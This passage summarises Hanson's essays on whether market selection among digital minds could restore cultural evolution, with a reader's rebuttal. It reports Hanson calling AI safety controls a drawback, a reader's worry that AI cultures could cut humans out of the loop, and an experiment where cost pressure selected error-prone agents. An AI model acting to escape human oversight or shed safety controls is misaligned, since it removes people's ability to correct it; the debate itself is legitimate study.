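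In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson considers whether AI could restore selection. People could make digital minds faster than the economy could grow, so the digital minds' wages would fall to subsistence level and unsuccessful AI cultures could fail. Hanson is less sure that AI cultures would vary. Easy communication would push them towards uniformity, though groups might manage the transition to AI differently. Developers catch up with one another quickly, which makes uniformity more plausible, at least for skills.

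*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* is more hopeful, because Hanson thinks people may let markets govern AI more freely than they let markets govern human life. He sees two obstacles. People might protect AIs from competition because they care about them, or force AIs to share human values because they fear them. He regards AI safety controls as a drawback, since they could prevent AI cultures from evolving.

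A reader objected that AI cultures might adapt by cutting humans "out of the loop altogether". The reader also noted that a culture can be adaptive because it spreads, because its members have many children, or because it earns its owners a profit. Selection among AI companies would favour whatever got them paid and copied. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows the danger on a small scale, because charging agents for words selected agents that made arithmetic errors. Hanson accepts that digital minds may change their values about as much as humans would have changed theirs without AI. For those who do not accept this, the controls he considers a drawback are a reason to limit the competition.
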